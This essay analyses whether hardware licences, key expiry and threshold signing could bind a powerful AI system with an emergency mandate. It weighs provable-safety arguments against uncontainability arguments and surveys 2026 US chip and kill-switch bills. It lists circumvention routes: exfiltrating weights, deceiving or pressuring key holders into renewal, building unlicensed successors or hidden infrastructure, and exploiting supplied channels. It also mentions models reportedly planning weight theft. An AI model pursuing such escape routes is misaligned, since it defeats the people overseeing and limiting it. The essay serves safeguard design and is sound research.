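# How a capable AI could circumvent an externally enforced expiry date, and whether any design would hold

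## What an externally enforced expiry is

An externally enforced expiry is a limit on how long an AI system can act, and it takes effect whatever the system's own goals are. It is meant for a situation in which people face an acute danger, such as an engineered pandemic or a wave of attacks by other AI systems, and judge that only a very capable AI can end it in time. They give that AI a great deal of computing power, control over networks or laboratories, and the right to spend money and issue instructions. These unusual powers, which the system holds for a limited time and purpose, are its mandate. Its makers want the mandate to end when the danger does, whether or not the system is willing to step down.

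An expiry mechanism is a device or procedure outside the AI that ends its ability to act after a set time or amount of use. The lapse is the moment at which the AI's mandate ends because nothing has renewed it. Interest in such mechanisms arises because a system that gave back its powers unprompted would be better, but its makers would have trouble confirming that they had built one. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, observe that it is hard at present even to verify which goals a developer trained a model to follow, since models may not have precisely defined goals.

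### What a deadline can act on

To get anything done, an AI system needs computing power, a model that runs on it, and enough authority for its outputs to have effects. An expiry mechanism can take away any of these.

Most hardware proposals aim at computing power. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, use the term "offline licensing" for chips that perform operations only if they hold a licence to do so. A licence is a signed message that lets a chip run for a further limited period or number of operations, and the authoriser is the body that issues or withholds it. Locked hardware stops without a valid licence. Unlocked hardware runs regardless. In the version that Petrie and colleagues propose, which they call flexHEG, a tamper-proof enclosure holds the AI chip together with a "guarantee processor", a small separate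 processor that sits between the chip and the rest of the world and can block it from operating. (Another proposal, the embedded off-switch, would build the lock into the AI chip's own circuits.)

Expiry need not stop a device completely. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a device whose licence has run out could fall back on a "baseline ruleset", a short list of restrictive rules that still permits, for example, work on small clusters of chips. That is sensible for ordinary customers, but it makes the expiry of a mandate incomplete by a known amount, because the system keeps whatever computing the baseline allows.

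A deadline can also act on the model itself. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run it. The makers could store the weights only in encrypted form, which is useless without a key, and destroy the key on a set date. The flexHEG design already includes parts of this. Its hardware can encrypt weights before they leave a device, so that only particular other devices can read them, and its enclosure wipes its secret keys when it detects tampering. Wiping the keys on a set date would be an addition to the design. Destroying the key ends the model only if no other copy of the key and no readable copy of the weights exists. The main worry with this kind of deadline is therefore exfiltration, the unauthorised copying of weights or other secrets out of the place that holds them. One way to slow it is an egress cap, a limit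 on how much data may leave a site in a given time.

Authority is the most familiar target for an expiry date. It consists of passwords, access tokens, payment rights and the keys with which the system signs its orders. The certificate that identifies a website to a browser already has an end date, after which the browser warns the visitor. An AI's right to direct a laboratory or a power grid could expire in the same way. But the expiry only has an effect if the people and machines that receive the credential check it. A supplier who has followed the system's instructions for months may keep following them out of habit.

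An expiry that acts on only one target leaves the others intact. When licences run out, the weights are still on a disk. Destroying a key leaves chips and bank accounts working, and a system without credentials may still be running and have time to look for new ones.

### How a chip checks a licence

The authoriser signs each licence digitally with its private key. Every chip carries the matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot produce them, so taking a chip apart and reading out the public key does not help anyone forge a licence. If anyone alters a signed licence, for instance to lengthen its term, the check fails.

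A signature alone does not prevent someone from reusing last month's licence. To prevent this, the chip uses a nonce, a number used once. It generates a new random number, sends it to the authoriser, and accepts only a licence that contains that number. The chip rejects an old licence because it contains a different number. The nonce also prevents someone from stockpiling licences, provided that the chip keeps only one request open at a time.

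The authoriser also has to know what it is licensing. Attestation is a statement about a chip's identity and the software it is running, signed by the chip with a private key that the manufacturer placed inside it. This lets the authoriser confirm that the request comes from a real chip on its list and that the software enforcing the limit is still in place. The statement often concerns a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor meant to keep data and code safe even from the machine's owner. This environment can still leak information unintentionally through side channels, which are physical effects such as timing, power use or memory traffic.

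To renew its mandate, the chip sends the authoriser a nonce and an attestation. The authoriser checks the attestation, decides whether the mandate should continue, and signs a message that names the chip, the nonce and the new limit. The chip checks the signature and the nonce, resets its allowance and starts to count down. The chip stops when the allowance reaches zero. The count has to come from a part that nobody can wind back, and O'Gara and colleagues list counters that only go up, secure meters and real-time clocks among the components such mechanisms may need.

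The authoriser's private key is a very valuable secret, because anyone who had it could renew the mandate for ever. A key holder is a person or institution that controls all or part of the secret needed to sign a licence. A threshold scheme divides the secret so that at least *k* of *n* key holders must act together, which means the mandate lapses if *n* − *k* + 1 of them refuse. With five holders and a threshold of three, three refusals end the mandate. With a threshold of four, two refusals are enough, but losing two keys would also end it.

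The choice of the threshold *k* matters more than the cryptography around it. Petrie and colleagues mention two arrangements for government licences. In one, a licence from any government in a set is sufficient, and in the other, all or a majority must sign. The first is close to worthless as a safeguard for a deadline, because one willing government can license the system even if all the others refuse.

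### Withheld renewal and the stop signal

One can switch off a distant machine either by sending it an order to stop or by no longer sending it permission to run. Petrie and colleagues, in a footnote, call the time-limited licence the only reliable way to build a remote off switch, because a chip's owner controls what information reaches it and could block any stop signal. They have a human owner in mind, but the argument applies to anyone who controls what reaches the chip, which may well include an AI that administers a data centre's network as part of its mandate.

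A system governed by a stop signal keeps running unless the signal arrives, so a cut cable, a filtered message, an authoriser whom nobody can reach and a committee that cannot agree all work in its favour. Under a licence, the same events end the system's mandate because it must stop unless the licence is renewed, and it gains nothing by blocking the channel. To continue, it would have to get a genuine licence, forge one, corrupt the chip's count of time or use, defeat the hardware, or run on unlocked chips somewhere else. The dispute is over how hard these things would be for a system more capable than its designers.

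Withheld renewal also puts the burden of acting on those who want to prolong the mandate. Otherwise it ends, without anyone having to prove or even notice that something has gone wrong.

Relying on renewed licences makes the system less reliable. A network failure or a mislaid key can halt it halfway through the emergency it was built for, and people who fear this will ask for longer licences. But longer licences also let the system run for longer after the authoriser decides to stop it. If each licence lasts for a time *T* and the authoriser decides at an arbitrary moment to issue no more, the system runs on for up to *T*, and for *T*/2 on average. Petrie and colleagues suggest that, to keep security software current, a chip might have to install an update every three months or stop working, with an interval that the rule-setters can shorten or lengthen. Three months is reasonable for that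 purpose, but it would not enforce a six-week mandate. Daily licences cut the overrun to a day at most, but they require someone to be available, and able to refuse, every day. If the end date is fixed in advance, the authoriser can avoid the overrun by making the last licence expire on that date.

### The threat model

A threat model describes what an attacker knows, what it can do, and what would count as success. Here the attacker is the AI system that holds the mandate.

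The AI system knows the design of the expiry mechanism. Cryptographers make the same assumption about attackers, so they rely on keeping the keys secret rather than the mechanism. FlexHEG's design would be public anyway, because its designers want it to be fully open source so that rival states can inspect and trust it.

The AI system can prepare throughout its mandate. Unlike an outside intruder, it starts with legitimate access and work to do. Some of that work, such as buying equipment or hiring contractors, could also help it operate after the deadline, and the work would look the same to an observer whether or not the system intended that.

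The AI acts through software and through people, whom it can pay, persuade or mislead. At the start, it has no physical means of acting on its own, unlike the attackers that hardware researchers usually consider. Petrie and colleagues want enclosures that withstand highly motivated states, and O'Gara and colleagues likewise write of well-resourced attackers up to state level. Such attackers can work on a chip in a laboratory. The AI would need people to do this for it, so evidence of successful physical attacks is relevant only to the extent that it can enlist them. But unlike a chip smuggler, it has a trusted position within the organisation that runs the chips. If its mandate includes control of robots or factories, it may also gain physical means of its own well before the deadline.

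The system circumvents its expiry if it keeps useful power after the lapse, which takes more than a surviving copy. Weights on a forgotten disk do nothing, and a copy on a handful of chips may run, but slowly, in few instances, and with no authority over anything. But a copy that is inert on the day of the lapse can become dangerous later if somebody finds hardware for it, so designers cannot assume a leak is harmless just because nothing happened in the first week.

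The system could also circumvent its expiry without any copy leaving the building. Key holders might renew the mandate because the system had deceived them, or because so much had come to depend on it that they no longer dared to refuse. Or it might have built a successor that no licence covers. A renewal that key holders grant freely, on accurate information, is not circumvention, because the mechanism has worked as intended. Harm that the system does during the mandate is also outside the question, because an expiry mechanism limits only how long the system's power lasts.

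### Chip locks, tracking and shutdown powers in late 2026

The powers now before the US Congress are mostly stop signals. The best known is the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July 2026. It would direct the Department of Homeland Security to require the largest AI companies to keep the ability to stop or shut down their systems, and it would let the department order a slowdown or shutdown. Penalties for defying an emergency order would reach $20 million a day. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that the bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee at the end of November, and that Lieu hoped it would pass before the new Congress in January.

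Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* reports that the government would have no switch of its own. Officials would first have to determine that an incident had occurred, such as a system sabotaging a shutdown instruction or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. They would then issue a proportionate order, and the company would carry it out and preserve the weights. The system would therefore keep running until people had noticed the incident, decided what to do and acted, a dependence that a licence avoids.

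The bill's scope is also narrow. It covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, that a company offers to outside users, and that earn at least $500 million a year. It excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast points out that when an agent built on OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July, the breach began inside such a test and involved an unreleased model. The bill might also not cover an emergency system that a laboratory ran for a government and sold to nobody. A second House bill, the FRONTIER Act, also provides for an order to stop. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

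The measure closest to becoming law, the Chip Security Act, would have the Commerce Department require exporters of advanced AI chips to provide a way to track the chips' location or keep count of them, so that they do not end up in countries such as China. Maggie Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported in early December, citing unnamed sources, that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed had agreed to include the act in the final annual defence bill, which Congress had yet to pass. The act would show where chips are but would not give anyone the power to disable a diverted one, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review. Companies could comply through site inspections or sworn statements, without adding any new function to the chip.

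Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips, also has a tool that monitors chips without controlling them. On 30 November it announced that some overseas cloud providers would have to use the tool, Fleet Intelligence, which verifies which chips they have and where those chips are. It already covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that the company has disclosed no specific enforcement procedures or penalties. Nvidia says the software "cannot modify GPU configurations or underlying operations".

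Tracking has no mechanism for stopping a chip, but it is still of some use to people who want locks. Petrie and colleagues note that verifying a chip's location requires only that the chip can reliably attest to its identity, and a licensing scheme needs that ability too.

In 2025 Reuters reported that Representative Bill Foster, a former chip designer and co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, planned rules that would both track chips and prevent unlicensed ones from booting. Of the two, the act as it stands covers only tracking. In November 2026, Infobae reports, Foster announced a stricter bill for 2027 that would require each advanced processor to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting. This bill is the closest of these measures to an expiry mechanism. Whether it would amount to one depends on whether the licence can run out while a chip is working, how long it lasts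 and who signs it. A check only at the start would not end a mandate already under way.

Nvidia has opposed such locks on principle. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025), it wrote that its processors "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", and noted that the same products are used in CT scanners and air-traffic radar. This objection has force against a lock on every chip sold, since a failed renewal could shut down hospital equipment, but much less against a lock on only the machines that a mandate would use. However, Nvidia does not offer such machines, and by its own account the processors it has already sold are unlocked.

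## The view that mathematics and physics can bind a smarter system

Some researchers hold that an expiry mechanism could bind an AI system of any capability if the mechanism's designers prove that it works. The physicist Tegmark and the computer scientist Omohundro make the fullest case for this view in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). They argue that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. A more capable attacker is better at finding flaws that the designers overlooked, but it cannot find a kind of flaw that a proof has ruled out.

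### Why a proof would bind any mind

Proponents of this view rely on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program or circuit meets a specification, a precise statement of what it must always or never do. Unlike testing, which covers only the cases somebody thought to try, a proof covers every case the specification describes.

Finding a proof can be extremely hard, because the number of candidates grows exponentially with the length of the proof, but checking one is easy. Tegmark and Omohundro point to Metamath, a system for formal mathematics, whose checker is about 300 lines of code and takes time proportional to the length of the proof. People could therefore use programs written by an AI they do not trust. The AI would write a program and a proof that the program is safe, and a small checker written by humans would accept or reject the proof. The humans would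 have to understand the specification and the checker, but not the program or the proof.

They also claim that proof is the only safe route, based on Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement that holds in every structure satisfying a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. A computer has finitely many states, so they infer that if a safety property has no proof, some sequence of events violates it, and a capable enough attacker may find that sequence. The inference is sound if the axioms describe the machine completely, because one could then in principle check every state. In practice, a proof may exist but be too long for anyone to find, so failing to find one does not show that the mechanism is flawed.

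In 2023 the obvious objection was that verifying a whole operating system had taken people enormous effort. That objection has weakened. Tegmark's *Provably Safe AI* (2025) reported that success rates in automatic verification had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. AI tools that wrote code together with its proof succeeded 82% of the time in Dafny, a language built for verification, but only 27% of the time in Lean, a more general proof language. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), a specialist in formal methods reports verifying a complete system, from the application down to a chip design ready for the factory, in five weeks with consumer AI subscriptions. This is one expert's account of their own work, and the expert does not claim that others could repeat it.

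### Mortal AI and throttled AI

Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend proof from software to physical devices. Their "provably compliant hardware" would provably meet a formal specification. An example is a chip that runs only programs that come with a proof of safety, known as "proof-carrying code". They list several uses for combining the hardware with such code, two of which are expiry mechanisms.

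"Mortal AI" is proof-carrying code with a built-in expiry date, after which compliant hardware would not run it. The hardware would contain its own clock, built to the same standard.

"Throttled AI" runs on chips that need a steady supply of cryptographic tokens, an idea Tegmark and Omohundro credit to the physicist Anthony Aguirre. A regulator could issue the tokens as licences to an approved project, which would distribute them across its machines. Tegmark and Omohundro compare an AI that depends on short-lived tokens to dangerous bacteria that scientists breed to depend on a rare chemical, so that any that escape the laboratory soon die.

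Mortal AI is much harder to build than throttled AI, because the AI itself has to be proof-carrying code. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that such code will generally not be a neural network, since the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify. They hope that other AI tools will extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. Throttling works with any software, because the chip only counts operations and tokens. Makers who had to build an emergency system from today's neural networks could therefore throttle it but not make it mortal in this sense.

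### Governable AI

*Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) offers a more detailed design and a formal proof. It assumes an attacker with "infinite intelligence" that knows the full design and source code, can identify every vulnerability, and wants a catastrophe.

In this design, the AI has no direct access to the machinery it operates. It sends each command to a rule-enforcement module, a small, fully predictable program on a separate device. The module compares the command with the machinery's current state and with a set of rules that humans have signed. It then passes the command on, changes it into a permitted one, or replaces it with an instruction to do nothing. A security chip checks the module's signature before loading it, and the module checks the signature on the rules. The signing keys stay inside dedicated hardware on offline terminals, and the designers can require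 several officials to sign.

Wang and colleagues use a self-driving car as their example. A rule that permitted nothing after a given date would turn the module into an expiry mechanism. It would remove the AI's authority to act without affecting its computing power or weights.

The proof has three cryptographic premises:

- Each public key matches exactly one private key.
- Checking a signature recovers exactly the data that the signer signed.
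- Two different files never have the same hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents.

It also assumes that the module works as designed, and that humans can write adequate rules. Let *c* be the AI's command, *s* the state of the machinery and *q* the signed rules. The signature premises imply that the module running is the genuine one and that the rules it applies are *q*. Its output is therefore rectify(*c*, *q*, *s*), the corrected command. Adequate rules are by definition those for which

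rectify(*c*, *q*, *s*) ∈ Acceptable(*s*) for every *c* and every *s*.

So whatever the AI sends, the machinery receives an acceptable command. The result is strong because it holds for every *c*, including commands chosen by a mind far cleverer than the designers.

However, the proof assumes most of what a sceptic would doubt. Wang and colleagues exclude physical attacks on the hardware and treat the adequacy of the rules as a matter for governance. The proof also leaves out forgery, because every signature in it comes from running the signing procedure with some private key. They rely on existing literature about signature algorithms for the claim that nobody can forge a signature, and a licence depends on that claim.

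Their experiments show that the parts work. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, planned routes on grid maps and succeeded 90% of the time on the smallest maps and 10% on the largest. When the module returned each illegal move for another try, the model succeeded every time. The prototype also refused to load a module or rules that the experimenters had altered. However, the experiments used a weak model making honest mistakes, so they did not test the design against a hostile system more capable than its designers.

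### How long it takes to guess a secret

The cryptographic argument is strongest when an attacker can only guess. Suppose that renewing a mandate requires a secret of 128 random bits. On average, an attacker would have to try half of the 2^128 possible values, or about 1.7 × 10^38, to find the right one.

For the rate of guessing, Wang and colleagues imagine that each of the world's 8 billion people contributes a processor with 128 cores, and that each core tests 3 billion guesses a second. Together the processors test about 3.1 × 10^21 guesses a second. The expected time is then

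1.7 × 10^38 ÷ 3.1 × 10^21 per second ≈ 5.5 × 10^16 seconds, or about 1.8 billion years.

The chance of guessing the secret within a six-week mandate would be about one in 30 billion. Intelligence does not improve these odds if the secret is truly random and nothing about it leaks, because every untried value is then equally likely and no order of guessing is better than another.

Adding processors shortens the search proportionally, so a billion times as many would bring the expected time below two years. But each additional bit of key length doubles the work, and for a 256-bit key Wang and colleagues calculate about 6 × 10^47 years at the original rate. Energy also limits the search for a key that long. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes a minimum amount of energy, and a search that erased a single bit per guess would need more than a trillion times the energy that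 the Sun will emit in its lifetime.

### The hardness of ciphers is a conjecture

Wang and colleagues conclude that even an infinitely intelligent AI could break a cryptographic system only by trying every key. That would follow if the system had no mathematical shortcut, but nobody has proved this for any signature scheme in general use. Such a proof would also settle a major open problem in mathematics by showing that P differs from NP.

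Some schemes can be broken without trying every key. RSA, one of the signature algorithms that Wang and colleagues name, needs keys of about 3,000 bits to match the security of a good 128-bit cipher, because factoring the public key is far quicker than trying every private key. A large quantum computer could break RSA, though designers can choose newer schemes that they expect to resist one. The premise about hashes in Wang and colleagues' proof is false as written. A hash has a fixed length and there are more possible files than hashes, so some different files must share one. Cryptographers rely on the weaker claim that nobody knows how to find such a pair.

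Intelligence could matter a great deal here, since a system better at mathematics might find what human mathematicians have missed. Human error adds to the risk. In a 2024 discussion of provable safety, a commenter who had worked on provable security in cryptography recalled that proofs often turn out to be wrong or to use the wrong definition of security.

A mandate with a fixed number of renewals could avoid relying on the conjecture. Its makers could store a separate random code in the chip for each renewal and give the key holders the only other copies. The chance of guessing a 128-bit code would then be one in 2^128 per attempt, whatever mathematics the AI discovers. But the design would depend on the hardware keeping the codes secret, because anyone who read them could renew the mandate, which reading a public key would not allow.

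### Whether the machine is the one in the proof

Hardly anyone in this debate denies that verification improves software. Even Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who gave a talk titled *Formal Verification is Overrated*, broadly favours using AI to produce verified tools. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends verification for many vulnerable components but acknowledges that it cannot eliminate all risks. The disagreement begins when verification is extended from software to the physical device.

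In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and never directly to the world. For example, engineers verified that the landing software of the Perseverance rover, which reached Mars in 2021, was free of certain internal faults, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed or that a defective transistor would not stop the computer. Dickson adds that to apply a proof to a particular machine, someone would have to establish that its wires and transistors match the design and that nobody has added anything. He concludes that guaranteeing this requires intensive and continuous physical inspection.

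This applies to an expiry mechanism. A proof about a chip's logic doesn't cover side channels or physical tampering unless the model includes them, and researchers have defeated commercial secure hardware through effects that its designers left out. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge this gap. The problems they list as unsolved include how to bound the error between a device and its mathematical model, and how to prove that tamper sensors would detect every physically possible attack. The verification in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* likewise stops at the chip's design and doesn't cover the physical chip.

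In the discussion under Dickson's essay, Omohundro replied that physicists already have a complete formal theory of everything that happens under ordinary conditions, and that engineers need not verify arbitrary machines because they can design new ones to be easy to verify. His reply supports the premise that an accurate model of a device is possible, but it does not show that a particular chip matches its model. Another commenter objected that engineers rarely derive their models from fundamental physics. They use approximations that suit one application, calibrate them by measurement, and build in wide margins to allow for what the models miss.

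Omohundro accepts part of this. In the discussion of provable safety, he wrote that an adversary might act on a deeper level of physics than the model describes. For example, someone could alter how steel beams are made so that the engineer's assumptions about steel no longer hold. Omohundro would therefore also model the weaknesses of those assumptions. That narrows the gap, but people still accept the lowest level of any such model on evidence rather than proof.

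Other proponents ask for less than certainty. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a wider family of approaches. Agustin Martinez Suñe replied to Dickson that these do not depend on a failure rate of zero, because a specification may allow a small probability of harm. This answers the objection that the programme promises the impossible, but it also weakens the claim that a deadline binds any mind. A component's failure rate measured under normal use does not show how likely it is to fail when an intelligent adversary is trying to make it fail.

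In *Provably Safe AI* (2024), Goldhaber and Omohundro, who advocate this view, proposed a modest test of it, which was to design a mechanical lock that provably nobody can pick. Hatfield-Dodds offered to bet up to $10,000, at odds of up to ten to one, that nobody would succeed by the end of 2026. The person who took the bet later put their chance of winning below 10% because no relevant project had started, so their pessimism is only weak evidence that such a lock is impossible. But a chip that must stop on time under attack by a superhuman adversary is much harder to verify than a lock.

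### What "expired" would have to mean

Much of Dickson's essay concerns threats that are too complicated to specify. He argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body for years. In a comment published with the essay, a respondent said that proponents had narrower guarantees in mind, and quoted a list from Dalrymple and colleagues that includes AI hardware with a time limit or a remote kill switch. Designers can at least write the specification for a guarantee this narrow. "The chip performs no operation without a valid licence" refers only to the chip and its inputs, so it requires no model of the human body.

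Such a specification is easy to verify because it covers so little. For example, it might forbid a chip from performing any operation once its clock shows a certain date. If the clock stops the day before, the chip can run forever without violating the specification. A throttled chip doesn't need a clock if its specification only limits the number of operations per token, but a system can save its tokens and spread them over a longer period. Neither specification covers a copy of the weights on another machine, or payments and orders that the AI scheduled before the expiry date.

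*Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* (2025), a post by an advocate of these methods, says that proofs give assurance between the implementation and the specification, but not "between the spec and the world". Automating the specification makes this problem worse. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that automatic translations of ordinary language into formal specifications are usually well formed but often wrong in meaning, so proofs based on them give false assurance. The rule-enforcement module in Governable AI depends on such a translation, from rules in near-natural language. An expiry rule is short enough for people to write by hand in formal language, and they could then ask independent reviewers to describe situations that satisfy the rule but leave the AI with useful power.

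The proof also covers only machines that contain the mechanism. Tegmark and Omohundro compare its guarantees to laws of physics, and in a later talk Tegmark described the aim as making harm "impossible according to the laws of physics", but laws of physics apply to every machine. When a commenter under Dickson's essay suggested that a hostile AI could build its own hidden infrastructure, Omohundro called the problem "potentially huge". His long-term designs require all AI systems to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he thought the risk would be highest before that infrastructure existed.

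## The view that a smarter system will find a way the designers missed

Other writers see Omohundro's worry that an AI could build its own hidden infrastructure as a main reason to expect external controls to fail. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that humanity would lose a conflict with a superintelligent AI. In an online supplement to the book, *Can we just pull the plug?*, they respond to the suggestion that people could simply switch the machine off.

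Yudkowsky and Soares begin with the companies that run the machines. Turning off a data centre costs revenue, and when companies caught models planning to steal their own weights, they found reasons to dismiss each incident. They then argue that an AI smarter than people would have a strong incentive to hide its plans until nobody could respond. By the time its operators noticed an escape, it might be running in a rogue state's data centre, or as smaller copies on stolen computers. It would also understand its own vulnerabilities, and those of its operators, better than the operators did.

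This argument is a reply to the idea of a stop signal. Part of it does not apply to a lapse, which happens without anyone having to act, although a company could still press the key holders to renew. The rest applies to a deadline as much as to an off switch. It combines three independent claims: designers can block only the routes they think of, the system can act while its powers are greatest, and it can make the lapse irrelevant. Critics doubt that the case is complete. According to an article in Lawfare, Yudkowsky and Soares do not conclusively settle some questions, including whether a misaligned AI would actually succeed.

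### Routes that nobody listed

Designers of an expiry mechanism work from a list of ways around it, which can include only the ways they can imagine. *Strong uncontainability*, an essay on the limits of predicting advanced agents, uses the example of asking someone from the 10th century how people in the 20th might cool a house. They might suggest moving somewhere colder or diverting a stream through the living room, but not an air conditioner. Even with the blueprint, they would not expect it to work, because they do not know how pressure relates to temperature. An agent is strongly uncontainable if it has strategies that its overseers would not recognise as effective even after seeing them in full.

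This claim is stronger than the claim that a clever system is unpredictable. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the chess computer Deep Blue as the usual example of unpredictability, since anyone who could foresee all its moves could play as well as it did. But its opponents knew that each move would be legal. A strongly uncontainable agent, by contrast, has moves that its opponents do not know exist.

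There are two reasons to expect a smarter system to find a way its designers missed. First, some domains are rich and partly unknown, above all human psychology, where newly found ways to influence people have often surprised them. Second, people of the 10th century could not have contained people of the 20th, and no generation has good reason to think it is the first to know the true laws of nature. But people understand some domains well enough to set firm limits. For example, no agent, however clever, will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. *Strong uncontainability* leaves open whether the highest reasonable confidence in a sealed computer with no rich outputs is nearer 20% or 80%.

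Designers can define categories that cover every way a model could run after the expiry date. It must run on either locked or unlocked hardware, and a locked chip either has a valid licence or does not. But listing every category does not block every method, because a category such as "the chip runs without a valid licence" includes methods nobody has thought of. Designers can block even unknown methods by removing something that a whole category needs. For example, if no suitable unlocked chips are within reach, every method of running on them fails.

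### What the system can do before the deadline

The system can prepare during the mandate, while its powers are greatest, but a deadline takes away the patience that Yudkowsky and Soares count among the AI's advantages. A system with a six-week mandate can't wait indefinitely for a safe moment, as one with no end date could. It has to act within six weeks or lose its powers, so it might have to make an attempt that is likely to fail, though this helps only if someone can recognise the attempt.

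Current monitoring gives limited grounds for confidence. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that Anthropic tested its automated monitoring on 40 simulated attacks. Twenty went undetected in all ten trials, and the monitor caught only eight every time. OpenAI has since told its responders to pause an agent's activity after an alert unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. Like a licence, this rule makes stopping the default, but it takes effect only after an alert.

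The expiry mechanism can work perfectly and still fail to stop the system. For example, the chips may stop on time, with no forged signature, while a copy runs elsewhere. Yudkowsky and Soares also mention computers "that humanity wouldn't turn off", which would include any machine that people had come to depend on. Each of these routes requires an opportunity, such as a way for the weights to leave, spare hardware to run them on, or key holders who dare not refuse. None requires unknown physics or even superhuman insight. Designers can investigate such opportunities before they grant a mandate, unlike routes they are unable to imagine.

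### A theorem about containment

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that containment must fail. The best-known attempt, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021), relies on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will finish or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can answer this correctly for every program and every input.

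Alfonseca and colleagues represent the AI as a program *R* that receives the state of the world, *D*, as its input. They call it containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm to humans, and otherwise allows it to act. Such a strategy needs a procedure, Harm(*R*, *D*), that always finishes and correctly says whether running *R* on *D* will harm humans. They show that no such procedure exists:

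1. Suppose that Harm works for every program and every input.
2. Take any program *T* and any input *I*. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs *T* on *I* and then, if *T* finishes, carries out a harmful action.
3. Running *T* harms nobody, because *T* is isolated from the outside world. HaltHarm therefore does harm if and only if *T* halts on *I*.
4. Applying Harm to HaltHarm would then reveal whether *T* halts on *I*, for every *T* and *I*. Turing proved that impossible, so Harm cannot exist.

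To apply this result to superintelligence, they assume that such a system could run any program on any input, and that at least one of its possible actions harms humans. They conclude that no single algorithm can solve every instance of the containment problem. They accept that approximate methods might work well, with an error rate that is arbitrarily small but never zero.

### Why the theorem does not apply to a deadline

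The theorem concerns a procedure that has to judge every possible program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, points out that engineers are interested in particular programs. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but mathematicians can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, engineers can write a program whose properties are easy to check.

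An expiry mechanism has an even easier task, because it does not have to assess the program. Alfonseca and colleagues require a control strategy to let harmless programs continue, whereas an expiry mechanism stops every program, harmful or not. Let Expire(*R*, *D*, *n*) mean "run *R* on *D* for at most *n* steps, then stop". This procedure finishes for every *R*, every *D* and every finite *n*, without anyone needing to know what *R* would have done next. A chip that counts operations against a licence carries out this procedure.

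Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, agree that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, meaning that its outputs always satisfy a given standard. But if engineers build a system so that it always halts, the question becomes decidable in principle, though the checking may take far too long in practice. They suggest, among other things, a global counter that forces the system into a final state after a set number of steps.

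A language model stops after a fixed number of steps each time it produces an answer, but an agent calls the model repeatedly in a loop that may never end, so a limit on each answer doesn't limit how long the agent runs. The counter has to cover the outermost loop, which is a reason to count operations on the chip rather than in the software that runs the agent.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They argue that restricting the kind of program won't work for superintelligence, because a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty must be able to run general programs and take in the state of the world. That is a fair objection to restricting the AI, but an expiry mechanism restricts the hardware, so the AI running on it can be as general as its makers like until the count runs out. A later paper, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI*, also argues from undecidability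 that sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably, but even if that is right, the AI will still stop when the chip does.

The theorem is more relevant to renewal. An authoriser who issues a licence only after concluding that the system is harmless is trying to answer the same question as Harm. The theorem does not make this impossible for one particular system, but CSER concedes that complex programs can be very hard to predict in practice. A fixed end date avoids the question, but it does not limit what the program does in its first *n* steps, which may include starting another program on a machine with no counter.

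### Channels that do not exist and channels that a mandate supplies

The main reply to Yudkowsky and Soares is that intelligence cannot create a physical channel that does not exist. A system with no network connection cannot send data over a network, however well it reasons. Arbital makes a similar point with noughts and crosses, where a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy, because the game has so few possible moves. Yudkowsky and Soares know the objection. According to *Resources for Chapter 6*, their book discusses the point that a superintelligence cannot break the laws of physics.

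One objection is that a real situation always includes more than the game. Arbital notes that every computer is part of an extremely complicated real world, so a machine may have physical effects that its designers never counted as outputs. Side channels are known examples. This objection weakens the reply but does not refute it, because designers can use distance, shielding and wide margins to guard against effects they have not identified.

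The other rejoinder is harder to answer, because it concerns channels that the makers provide on purpose. Alfonseca and colleagues describe proposals to isolate an AI completely or to let it answer only yes or no, and they observe that the most secure arrangement could make the AI useless. A system that is to end a pandemic has to order supplies, instruct laboratories and exchange data with hospitals. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each channel has an independent 1% chance of containing a route that reviewers missed. With five channels, the chance that at least one does is about 5%. With 100 channels, it is

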